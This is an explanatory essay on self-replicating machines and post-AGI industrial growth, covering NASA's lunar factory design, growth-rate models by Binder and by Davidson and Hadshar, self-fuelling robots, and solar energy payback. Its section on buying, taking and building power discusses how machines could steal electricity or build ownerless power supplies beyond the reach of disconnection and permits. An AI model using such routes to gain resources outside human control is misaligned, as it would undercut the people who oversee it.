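The best-known design came out of a NASA summer study in 1980. The organisers had decided to avoid full self-replication as too controversial, but NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, joined the meetings and insisted that somebody work on it. According to Freitas and Merkle, four participants, including Freitas, then set up their own team. An earlier NASA working group had calculated that, starting with 100 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, machinery that could copy itself would take less than 20 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells, compared with 6,000 years for ordinary machinery.

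*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the team's design, which starts with a 100-tonne "seed" that unpacks itself into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig lunar soil from a ring-shaped pit around the disc. A chemical plant separates the soil into elements, other machines cast and cut these into parts, and robots assemble the parts into more machinery. A roof of solar cells supplies about 1.7 megawatts of electricity. The factory can expand at its edges or build separate seeds for other sites. People on Earth could run it by remote control, in which case it might have closure for parts and energy but not for control.

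The team first chose a copying time of one year, then estimated the equipment a factory would need to make 100 tonnes of its own components in that time. So the study doesn't show that a lunar factory would copy itself in a year. The estimates are also very loose. The machines that make the parts might weigh from 137 kilograms to 20 tonnes, and the whole seed factory might need from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the numbers as crude and the design as a proof of principle.

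The study's most striking claim is that the factories could be producing about a million tonnes a year after ten years, and after 18 years roughly as much as all human industry at the time. This depends on a second assumption, that all the existing factories work together on each new one, so that a hundred factories finish the next copy in a hundredth of a year. If each factory builds its own copy, growth is much slower:

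| Working years | Calendar years | Output if each factory builds its own copy (tonnes a year) | Output if all factories build each copy together (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1,600 | 8,300 |
| 10 | 20 | 51,200 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 36 | 13 million | 3.7 billion |

The study counts two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would be idle during the two-week lunar night. A factory that copies itself in one working year therefore has a doubling time of two calendar years.

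Designers could limit this growth. In one plan, each factory makes three copies and then switches to making useful products, so the number of factories reaches 40 after three generations and stays there.

### What Earth would still have to send

The team also calculated how much soil a factory would have to dig for each kilogram of new factory. The amount depends mainly on which element is hardest to get enough of. A factory designed around 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. One that used the same 84 elements as American industry, in the same proportions, would need nearly 3,000 kilograms, or about 300,000 tonnes for a 100-tonne copy.

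Most of that digging is for the last few per cent of the material. In each case the team examined, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil was enough for 90 per cent closure. Freitas and Gilbreath therefore suggest that it may be cheaper to make 90 to 95 per cent of each factory on the Moon and import the rest. Electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments are good candidates for import because they are light and hard to make.

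Growth would then depend on rockets delivering supplies from Earth. Each copy would need 5 to 10 tonnes, so once 256 factories were each making a copy, they would need 1,300 to 2,600 tonnes in one working year.

These percentages refer to chemical elements, and a factory with the right elements may still be unable to make the right parts. The team's remedy, adding a machine for each missing part, works only if the list of parts stops growing. The list grows forever if each part requires, on average, one or more new parts, but if the average is 0.8, a list that starts with 1,000 parts stops at 5,000.

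The team correctly argued that the list must end, because the world's machines contain a finite number of different parts. But the list might not end until it includes most of a modern economy. The team acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### From the plan to the laboratory

The team wanted to begin on Earth, in four phases:

- **Phase A:** A robot assembles a copy of itself from supplied parts and copies its program into the new robot. The copy must then do the same, which the team called the Fertility Test.
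- **Phase B:** The robot also assembles other useful products.
- **Phase C:** The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots. It must make all the parts, including those of the machines that make parts.
- **Phase D:** The robot receives only soil and minerals.

NASA never funded the programme. Frosch left when the administration changed in 1981, and Freitas and Merkle report that the new leadership turned the plan down. Other laboratories have since carried out parts of it. The Johns Hopkins robot of 2003 did most of what Phase A requires, if its copies worked as well as its makers said. A RepRap does part of Phase C when it turns plastic thread into printer parts, but people have to assemble the parts. No one has completed Phase C, in which a robot would have to make its own motors and electronics.

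### Deserts, staged growth and printed motors

Deserts also offer plenty of sunlight and empty land, and are much easier to reach. Freitas and Gilbreath retell a story by Freeman Dyson about a machine that builds copies of itself from desert rock, and whose descendants supply ten times as much electricity as the United States used. In the story, Congress allows the machines to multiply only if each one keeps a record of the original landscape and restores it when it leaves. In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a system of self-reproducing desert machines powered by sunlight and made from ordinary soil. On Earth, such machines would have to compete with conventional factories that can order parts from anywhere.

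Later lunar plans no longer relied on a seed that could copy itself on arrival. In 2013 Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with simpler equipment, which people on Earth would operate remotely. Their paper, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, estimates that as little as 12 tonnes, landed over about 20 years, could start an industry that gradually makes more of its own equipment until it needs nothing from Earth. By then it would have 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, or as much as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots if manufacturing went faster. The wide gap shows how sensitive such forecasts are to their assumptions.

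This approach avoids the hardest requirement of the NASA design, that everything must work together from the beginning. If the industry can't yet make its own bearings, engineers can keep shipping them from Earth while they work out how to make them locally. But the industry isn't a full replicator until all such deliveries stop, and the hardest parts to make will probably be left until last.

Every robot needs electric motors. Alex Ellery, a Canadian engineer who aims to develop a fully self-replicating machine for the Moon, has worked on 3D-printing them from materials that a lunar plant could extract. A printer that could make its own motors would have much higher closure than a RepRap, but it would still need electronics, a power supply and something to assemble the parts.

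### The growth rate of an economy that copies itself

A national economy already contains nearly all the machines that the lunar engineers were trying to fit into 100 tonnes. If robots replaced its workers, its maximum growth rate would be the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

An imaginary economy with only two products shows how this works. To build a robot takes half a year of work by one robot and a year's use of one machine tool. To build a machine tool takes a year of each. The economy grows fastest with 78 robots for every 100 machine tools:

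| | Number now | New ones, per year | Robot-years needed | Tool-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 78 | 44 | 22 | 44 |
| Machine tools | 100 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | | | 78 | 100 |

All the robots and tools are busy, and both stocks are growing at a rate of 56 per cent a year. To find this rate, call it g, and let R and T be the numbers of robots and tools. The work that the new machines require must equal the work available:

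R = g(0.5R + T)

T = g(R + T)

Together these give 1/g² − 1.5/g − 0.5 = 0, so g is about 0.56. New machines start helping to build others at once, so the economy grows by 75 per cent in a year and doubles in 1.23 years. If 10 per cent of the machines wear out each year, the growth rate g falls from 56 to 46 per cent and the doubling time rises to 1.5 years.

An economy with the wrong mix of machines cannot grow this fast at first. With 20 robots and 100 tools, for example, the robots can build at most 40 more robots a year, which leaves 60 tools idle. The economy has to make up its shortage of robots before it can grow steadily.

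### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes the same kind of calculation for 402 American industries. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but that there is no other new technology. He defines AGI as AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

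His data come from input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for instance, buy ore and electricity, while aircraft makers buy aluminium. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. That is good evidence for the method when an economy changes moderately over five years, but weaker evidence when an economy doubles every year.

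Binder's model removes the workers and adds two industries, one making robots and the other running data centres. Every other industry must buy enough from them to replace its staff. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working day and night, replaces about four employees. He also assumes a server with eight AI processors costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 employees.

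His technical series gives these growth rates:

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free and factories run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with factories running as in a national emergency | 0.79 | 11 months |
| The same, with costlier mining and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
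| The same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing has little effect on how quickly the economy doubles, because an economy growing this fast puts most of its effort into machinery, metals and buildings. The main uncertainty about computing is how much an AI would need to match a human brain, and the estimate he uses has a plausible range of a factor of 10,000. When he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, which covers only part of that range, the economy still doubles in just over two years with factories running as they do now.

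In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing figures to be more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. A later instalment raised them again by letting the automated economy choose different production methods, such as leaving out the offices and canteens that machines don't need. Cheap labour also makes older methods attractive, because American industry has spent decades replacing workers with equipment. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers but less machinery per tonne of steel than a modern one. By combining methods from five different years between 1947 and 2017, and making other changes, he estimates doubling times of four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the one-year figure because only 97 of 398 industries make products that he could compare across the decades, and he is unsure how far cheaper, less durable equipment could replace the kind in use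 now.

### Delays and raw materials

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and this delay slows a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one. If machines enter service L years after they are made, the growth rate g satisfies g × e^(gL) = g₀, where g₀ is the growth rate without a delay. In the two-product economy, a six-month delay lengthens the doubling time from 1.23 to 1.5 years, and a two-year delay lengthens it to 2.3 years.

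In the table above, the delays average one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Builders use their materials gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. A year falls between the building times Denain and Rivière give for robot factories in China and in most Western countries.

Ores would also become poorer as the economy grew, and copper is the most serious case among the major metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require as much again, about 35 years of mining at today's rate, if the new ones contained as much copper as the existing ones. Once the economy was ten times its present size, mines would need roughly three times as much equipment for each tonne. But Binder points out that mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so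 even large increases in its cost would have a small effect on growth. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical equipment. Oil is a bigger problem, because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, Binder's separate analysis of energy, identifies power supply as the tightest limit with current technology.

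### Getting from today's economy to the fastest-growing one

Today's economy is like the workshop with 100 tools and 20 robots, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery to grow at the maximum rate. Binder therefore models the transition separately, using a simplified version with 71 industries. In this model, machinery and metal production double within months, because they start small and other industries can spare resources for them. Electricity production takes about four years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment, and about two more years to double again. Robot production, currently in the tens of thousands a year for humanoids, would rise to tens of millions within a few years.

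The model calculates the fastest path for a planner who can see the whole economy and never invests in the wrong thing. Real investors would make mistakes, and some would wait for others to go first, but they would not need to commit much money. In a simpler version of the calculation, investors who put only 0.1 per cent of national output into the automated sector each year double the economy in about twelve years, because the sector reinvests everything it makes.

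Past booms were slower than the growth Binder's model predicts. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, a contribution to an online debate about growth, notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13 per cent a year at its peak and that China's electricity production grew by about 14 per cent a year between 2004 and 2007. At these rates, doubling takes more than five years. It also argues that a tenfold increase in physical capital within ten years would be far too expensive with today's technology, although better technology might make it possible. Binder's model produces a larger increase with today's production methods because its economy doesn't run out of workers. South Korea and China had to train people to run each new plant and also devoted part of their output to consumption, so their record doesn't refute the model, though no economy has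 ever come close to the growth it predicts.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) ask the same question but allow technology to improve. They expect growth to go through three stages, though they call their paper a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It would watch each worker through sensors, give them advice, and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers could become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold.

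That seems too high. The threefold gain from better organisation comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, which may also have better locations or charge higher prices. When Binder's series uses similar data, it counts only about a third of the gap as something AI could close. More and better workers would also need more equipment and materials. In the two-product economy, doubling the number of robots without adding tools would hardly increase output.

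In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers, and a whole set of factories begins to build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- **From existing factories:** In a year, American manufacturing adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to replace them. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
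- **From the cost of a robot:** A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year pays for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly would raise this to between one and two years, and replacing the office staff involved in making robots might bring it back to about one.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that the first doubling would take about a year, but give a figure of a few years in an appendix. Both figures are compatible with Binder's estimate, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both studies depend on the ratio of American industry's output to the value of its equipment.

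The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things on a very small scale. Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times could then fall to days or weeks, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They also expect robots to become cheaper as more are made, so that the growth rate itself doubles after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

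This rule cannot hold for long. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. If this continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite in six years. When Davidson and Hadshar extend their most optimistic version to the largest number of robots the Earth could power, they get a doubling time of less than a second. They instead set the limit at days or weeks, and acknowledge that factories or other equipment might not become cheaper as quickly as robots. These machines would also have to reproduce an entire industry, whereas rats and fruit flies make only more rats and fruit flies.

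### If AI cannot do all the work

All these growth rates depend on machines doing every job the industry needs. Binder says current AI is not close to this, and that he has tried and failed to automate his own job. He argues that an AI able to do every kind of office work could also control a robot, because office work such as animation and engineering already requires an understanding of movement and space. He thinks the hardware is good enough, since people have handled radioactive material and built underwater structures by remote control for decades.

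Remote control shows that machines can do skilled physical work when something intelligent operates them. But people used it only where they couldn't go themselves, so it doesn't show that robots would be as fast or as cheap as workers on a factory floor. According to a staff member, the humanoids at the Liuzhou training centre are still far behind people even on simple tasks.

Even if some tasks are hard to automate, Binder expects growth to continue for a while. If people have to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 can move to that task, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. By then, he thinks, AI will probably have learned to do the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right, but if output doubled every year, the economy would reach that limit in a little over four years, or a little over two if people had to do one task in five.

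The argument also assumes that everyone can do the remaining work. If that work is setting up chip plants or tracing faults in furnaces, many people could not learn it quickly. Suppose that 5 per cent of workers do these jobs now and only 10 per cent in total could be trained for them. Production could then double only once before there were too few people to do the work. The supply of people would also limit production if robots could attempt every task but needed a person's help for three minutes in each hour.

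Chips are the most likely source of such a problem. They make up a small share of the economy's physical capital, which is one reason they are only a minor obstacle in Binder's model. But a small industry can still slow the growth of a large one if nobody knows how to expand the small one quickly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* acknowledges that chips, robots and other complex machinery have long supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does.

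### Slow adoption and regulation

Companies often take years to adopt a technology that already works. Binder replies that this would at worst delay the explosion, and that a few years matter little when AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a good answer if the delay happens only once. But if every new generation of machines has to wait for customers, permits or insurance, the wait slows growth for as long as it continues, just as a construction delay would. A two-year wait would nearly double the doubling time in the two-product economy.

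People might also prefer to consume more of what the machines make instead of reinvesting it. Americans now consume about four-fifths of their output, largely because they lack the workers to run many more factories. Binder calculates that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested half its output. He expects owners to reinvest more, because a country or company that reinvested less than its rivals would soon fall behind. If so, rivalry between owners would drive the growth, which might continue long after most people had what they wanted.

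He gives a similar answer about regulation. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China might gain a much larger industry. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Hadshar's note, summarises him as claiming that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. However, his faster estimates assume that AGI removes all the time builders now spend on permits.

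Competition between governments makes a permanent worldwide ban unlikely, but a government that wants the machines may be unable to build them. A few governments could delay the others by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. These restrictions would matter most before any country had an automated industry that could make its own chips.

### Critics

Many economists expect far less growth. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. The two results are compatible, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of partial automation and Binder calculated what would follow from complete automation.

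The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts more of the premise, including an intelligence explosion and much faster scientific progress, but its growth forecasts are still orders of magnitude below those of earlier work by Davidson and by the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It criticises the economic theory behind their forecasts, in which growth comes from new ideas that the economy itself produces. This criticism matters less for Binder's calculation, in which machines multiply without any new ideas, than for Davidson and Hadshar's later stages, which depend on technology improving quickly.

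Another criticism is that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. A reader who shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum. Estimating the likelihood would also require knowing how soon AI could run a chip plant or repair a furnace without help, which input-output tables don't include.

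## Energy: how a replicator could expand its own supply

A growing population of machines in an automated industry needs more energy each year. A robot that can swap its own battery at a charging station needs less help from its owner, but the station still gets its electricity from a power plant. If that plant can supply 100 robots, the 101st can run only when another stops. The number of robots can keep rising only if people or machines build new power plants faster than the old ones wear out.

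Several teams have worked on robots that refuel themselves, some by collecting food as animals do. None could build a new power source, but they show how much energy a machine can gather compared with what it needs.

### Robots that feed themselves

Around 2000, researchers in Bristol built a prototype called SlugBot to hunt slugs. *Towards True Robot Autonomy*, a paper from the University of the West of England, lists their reasons for choosing slugs: they are slow, have no shell or skeleton, and can number 200 per square metre in a wheat field. SlugBot searched the ground with a camera on a 1.5-metre arm, under red light that made slugs look bright and grass dark. It was meant to carry its catch to a tank where microbes would ferment the slugs into gas. A fuel cell would then turn the gas into electricity to recharge the robot. The tank would stay in one place because hauling it over soft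 ground would use too much energy.

When this phase of the project ended in 2001, the prototype could find a plastic slug in the laboratory and "almost collect" it, but could not navigate. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* reports that the arm worked well, but that the fuel system would never have generated enough energy for the robot to work on its own.

The same researchers then tried microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest food and pass electrons to an electrode. Their next robot, EcoBot-I, weighed 960 grams and ran on refined sugar, without batteries or solar panels, according to the University of the West of England's *EcoBot I*. People injected the sugar, and the robot's waste products eventually poisoned its bacteria.

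*Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006) describes EcoBot-II, a robot that ran on dead flies, one in each of its eight fuel cells. The cells slowly charged a bank of capacitors, which store electricity and can release it quickly. Once these were full, the robot rolled a short way towards a light, measured the temperature, sent the reading by radio and stopped to recharge. In the long trials it ran for about 11 days and travelled about two metres. The paper reports one move every 14 minutes, but the 150 moves it lists for this test work out at one every 106 minutes.

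The eight flies contained about 701 joules of chemical energy. EcoBot-II used 9.5 joules of it, or 1.35 per cent, at an average power of ten millionths of a watt. The fuel cells did better on a laboratory bench, converting about 16 per cent of the energy in flies. But even a perfect fuel cell would need nearly half a million flies a day to supply 500 watts, a reasonable figure for a working robot. EcoBot-II also relied on people to load the flies and keep the cells moist.

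EcoBot-III, a robot completed in 2010, had an artificial digestive system and could collect food and water from its surroundings (Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, *EcoBot-III*). Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010) credits it with the first synthetic gut that could deal with the waste from digestion. The robot had 48 fuel cells and moved along a steel track between a supply of partly treated sewage and a supply of water. The Engineer reports that it ran for seven days before a pump broke. During that week it used its energy only to gather more food. According to Scientific American, the EcoBots still had to sit and charge before each short burst of activity. A replicator would need a large energy surplus because it must also build a copy of itself.

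Burning food releases far more power than digesting it in a fuel cell. The Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot, or EATR, was a design for a military vehicle that would cut up plants with a saw and burn them. The American company Robotic Technology Inc. came up with the idea in 2003, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for some of the development. Popular Science's *Cyclone Biomass Engine Takes Next Step in Powering DARPA’s EATR Bot* (2009) reports that engineers had connected a plant-burning furnace to a steam generator and expected the system to drive a 16-horsepower engine. That is about 12 kilowatts, or a billion times the average power of EcoBot-II.

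But the vehicle would also have to find the plants. Robotic Technology Inc.'s *EATR* describes a planned first demonstration in which the engine would charge the batteries for the sensors, computers and arm but would not drive the vehicle. According to Biodiesel Magazine, the company projected that 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation would yield one kilowatt-hour, enough to drive two to eight miles. The company expected to have a prototype by April 2011. Zeilah (2012), in *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robots*, was still investigating how such a vehicle could recognise and collect its fuel. The company's project page, *Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR) Project*, still describes EATR as advancing towards commercialisation.

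### Sunlight and land

Solar-powered robots have done much better. Melhuish and colleagues cite NASA's Mars rover Spirit as a robot that already supported itself, because solar panels powered its exploration. Its twin, Opportunity, landed in 2004 and drove more than 30 kilometres, over 50 times the distance its designers had planned. But that took years, and The Engineer points out that the Apollo 17 astronauts covered more than 34 kilometres of the Moon in three days. A rover can wait for its batteries to charge, but a factory robot that waited most of the day would produce very little.

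A robot that draws 500 watts day and night needs 12 kilowatt-hours a day. At a sunny site, each square metre of ground receives about 5 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a day, so a one-square-metre panel that converts 20 per cent of it delivers about 1 kilowatt-hour. The robot would need about 12 square metres of panels. With one square metre on its back, it could work for only about two hours a day.

Storage losses increase the panel area needed. If the robot draws 4 kilowatt-hours directly from the panels and the other 8 from a battery that returns 85 per cent of the energy it takes in, it needs 13.4 square metres of panels. With a cheaper battery that returns 55 per cent, it needs 18.5. Clouds, winter and the gaps between rows of panels would increase the area further.

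No robot could carry that many panels around a factory. They have to stay in one place, which means that the robot needs land as well as energy. The area is still small compared with what a robot would need if it lived on plants or insects:

| Energy source | What a 500-watt robot would need |
|---|---|
| Flies, at EcoBot-II's efficiency | About 36 million a day |
| Dry vegetation, at EATR's projected efficiency | 16 to 65 kg a day, from 0.6 to 2.4 hectares |
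| Solar panels | 12 square metres, before storage losses |

The figure for vegetation assumes good land that yields ten tonnes of dry plant matter per hectare each year. The robot would need 500 to 2,000 times as much land as it would with solar panels, because plants store well under 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches them and the engine then wastes most of what they store. The robot would also use some of its energy to gather the plants.

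A million robots would need at least 12 square kilometres of solar panels just to keep running, which is less than many airports cover. Mining ore, smelting metal, and making more robots and panels would take extra energy.

### Energy payback and growth

Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. The *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute, puts it at about one year for current solar systems, depending on location, and puts their lifespan at about 20 years. Using figures from the report's 2021 edition, pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years for a Chinese-made rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada. Payback times have fallen partly because panels need less silicon. An earlier edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics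 Report* shows that manufacturers used about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024.

These payback times would probably be longer for a replicator that ran entirely on sunlight. Analysts usually count each unit of solar electricity as the amount of fuel a power station would have burned to generate it. If power stations are 40 per cent efficient, one kilowatt-hour of solar electricity counts as 2.5 kilowatt-hours of fuel. A panel factory that burns gas for heat uses fuel directly, so a kilowatt-hour of its heat counts for less than half as much as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. A solar-powered replicator would have to make that heat from electricity, so a published payback time of one year could mean anything from 1 to 2.5 years, depending on how much heat its factories need.

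The growth rate depends on three numbers: the payback time P in years, the share s of the energy output that goes into building more plant, and the fraction d of the plant that wears out each year. The yearly growth rate g is

g = s/P − d

and the doubling time is 0.693/g. Suppose that half the output goes into new plant and 4 per cent of the plant wears out each year. With a payback of one year, g is 0.46 and the power supply doubles in 1.5 years.

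A replicator has to make much more than panels, however. It also needs batteries, robots, mines, smelters and the factories that make all of these. If the rest of the machine takes four times as much energy to make as the panels do, the payback for the whole system is five years instead of one, and doubling takes 11.6 years:

| Payback for the whole system | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Reproduction number |
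|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.46 | 1.5 years | 12.5 |
| 2 years | 0.21 | 3.3 years | 6.25 |
| 5 years | 0.06 | 11.6 years | 2.5 |
| 12.5 years | 0 | Never | 1 |

The last column gives how many new plants an average plant can supply the energy to build before it wears out. At a wear rate of 4 per cent a year, that takes 25 years on average. With a five-year payback, each plant could still replace itself two and a half times, but the doubling time is nearly eight times as long as with a one-year payback, because wear takes 4 percentage points from a growth rate of only 10 per cent. If the owners also cut the reinvested share from a half to a fifth, growth would stop.

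A short payback time for solar panels therefore sets only an upper limit on how fast a complete replicator could grow. The system would approach that limit only if everything else took little energy to make.

### Growth with and without fossil fuel

Binder's analysis of power supply extends this idea to every industry. He calculates how long each industry would have to run to make as much of its own product as is needed, directly or indirectly, to build and equip it. Steel mills, for instance, contain steel, and so do the machines that made their equipment. An industry for which this payback time is long limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

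He compares an economy that uses today's mix of energy sources with one that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms. In both, robots and computers do all the work, and factories run as fast as they would in a national emergency.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 1.6 years |
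| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Robots' and factories' computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **7 months** | **17 months** |

A power station today quickly generates as much electricity as was used to build it, because builders and manufacturers get much of their energy by burning fuel directly. In the solar economy, electricity has to replace that fuel. Solar farms also need more equipment than gas-fired power stations for the same output.

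Binder calls energy production the tightest limit on growth. This is clearly true of the solar economy, where electricity alone would keep the doubling time above 13 months even if everything else were free. With today's fuels, energy limits growth only slightly more than machine tools do. Making all energy free in that version of the model cuts the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because the economy still has to make its machines and steel.

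Binder estimates a doubling time of one year with 2017 production methods, and closer to two years without fossil fuels. He thinks coal and gas could support growth for much longer than oil, but that their effect on the climate would become a problem before they ran out. An owner who ignored the climate could therefore expand faster, at least for a while, than one who took it into account.

### A power supply that could double in weeks

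These figures assume panels built to last for decades. A machine population that doubles every few months has less use for that durability, because most of its panels will always be new. Binder therefore asks how little energy it would take to make a solar power system that only had to last a year.

His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. It absorbs light with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that works at a thickness of half a thousandth of a millimetre. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium lines carry power to the factories.

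The complete system would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days if the power had to travel 1,000 kilometres. That would fall to about four days if the machines were right beside the panels, because the system would need less aluminium, which takes a lot of energy to smelt. This is a good reason to put a replicator's factories close to its panels.

The panel factories and smelters take energy to make too. An ordinary factory can spread this energy over decades of production, but in a fast-growing industry most factories are new and have not produced much yet. Payback therefore becomes longer as growth becomes faster. For the 1,000-kilometre system, Binder's estimates give

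g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is the growth rate per day. The 10.4 days is the payback if factories were free, and the other term adds the cost of building them. The solution is about 0.054 a day, so payback rises to about 19 days and the system could double in 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16. His other versions, with and without storage and long power lines, take between 9 and 23 days to double. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the 1,000-kilometre version would take 32 days before delays.

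No one has built such a system. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in large-scale production. One of the battery's catalysts needs to last a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI model Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories, so engineers would need to check the details. He advises against taking the exact figures too seriously, but thinks a payback of around ten days is fairly robust because the energy is spread over many components.

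Even if the equipment lasted only three months instead of a year, a system that produces the energy needed to replace itself in 19 days could still do so nearly five times. A larger problem is that the calculation covers only power. It shows that energy need not prevent an industry from doubling within weeks, but the industry would also have to make robots and chips that quickly. Algae can double in hours partly because each cell makes everything it needs internally, without power lines or separate factories.

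### Buying, taking and building power

A growing population of machines could get more energy by buying it, taking it or building its own supply. Each route depends on different decisions by people.

**Buying** electricity is the easiest option for a company that owns robots. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 500-watt robot uses $1.20 of electricity a day. The robot in Binder's example replaces work that costs $30 an hour, so the electricity bill would hardly affect its owner's decision to buy another. Ten million such robots would draw 5 gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce, and the factories and data centres that support them would need additional power.

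Somebody has to build those reactors or an equivalent supply. The power company has to agree to a connection, the grid must have enough capacity there, and regulators may have to approve new lines. Machines that buy their electricity can therefore multiply only as fast as power companies expand, which in Binder's model of the transition means a first doubling in about four years. The power company can also disconnect them, but it is unlikely to do so while the customer pays and breaks no rules. Disconnection thus works better as an emergency measure than as a general limit on growth.

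**Taking** energy requires the least equipment. Computer worms already do this by running on electricity that the owners of infected machines pay for. A stray robot could plug itself into a wall socket, but at 12 kilowatt-hours a day it would use more electricity than a typical British household, and the socket's owner could trace the cable to it. Theft works better for software, because a program that uses a little of each computer's power is much harder to notice.

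Stolen electricity also comes from power plants that people built, so the supply is limited. Foraging is limited too, because the hundredth SlugBot in a field might find hardly any slugs. A foraging population could grow quickly while there was food that nobody else was collecting, then only as fast as the plants or animals grew back. A million robots with EATR's projected efficiency would need 6,000 to 24,000 square kilometres of good farmland. Farmers would notice them long before there were that many, and whether the robots spread further would depend on how quickly people acted.

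**Building** a power supply is the only route that can keep up with exponential growth for long, but it also requires the most of a replicator. The machines must either make panels, wiring and batteries or buy them, and buying them makes growth depend on suppliers again. A company could start by buying panels from existing factories and make its own later. In NASA's lunar design, the factory would also expand its own power supply, a roof of solar cells, as it grew.

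On Earth, the machines also need land for the panels. A machine cannot own land under current law, so a person or company has to buy or rent it. Large solar farms usually need planning permission, and those that sell electricity or use the grid at night also need a grid connection. A remote site with its own batteries could do without the connection.

Government policy can slow construction even where the technology works. PV Tech's *German solar PV generation up 10% year-on-year* (2026) reports that Germany added 7 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first half of 2026, while analysts warned that proposed changes to the law could make small rooftop systems less profitable. Such changes matter to households because the income from a few panels has to justify their cost. An automated factory that used all its own electricity would depend much less on subsidies, though it would still need permission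 to build.

Permits and land rights limit only those who obey them or can be forced to. A government can fine a company that builds without permission or take its land, but if the machines had no owner, it would have to remove their solar panels itself. The panels would at least be easy to find, since they have to lie in the open and cover a large area.

### Limits from sunlight, land and waste heat

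If people allowed the building to continue, limited sunlight and land would eventually stop it. Binder's film delivers about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night at a sunny site. Film covering an area the size of the Sahara, about 9 million square kilometres, could supply about 360 terawatts, 20 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now. Covering all the land on Earth could supply about 6,000 terawatts at the same output, but much of that land gets less sun, and none would be left for farms, forests or cities.

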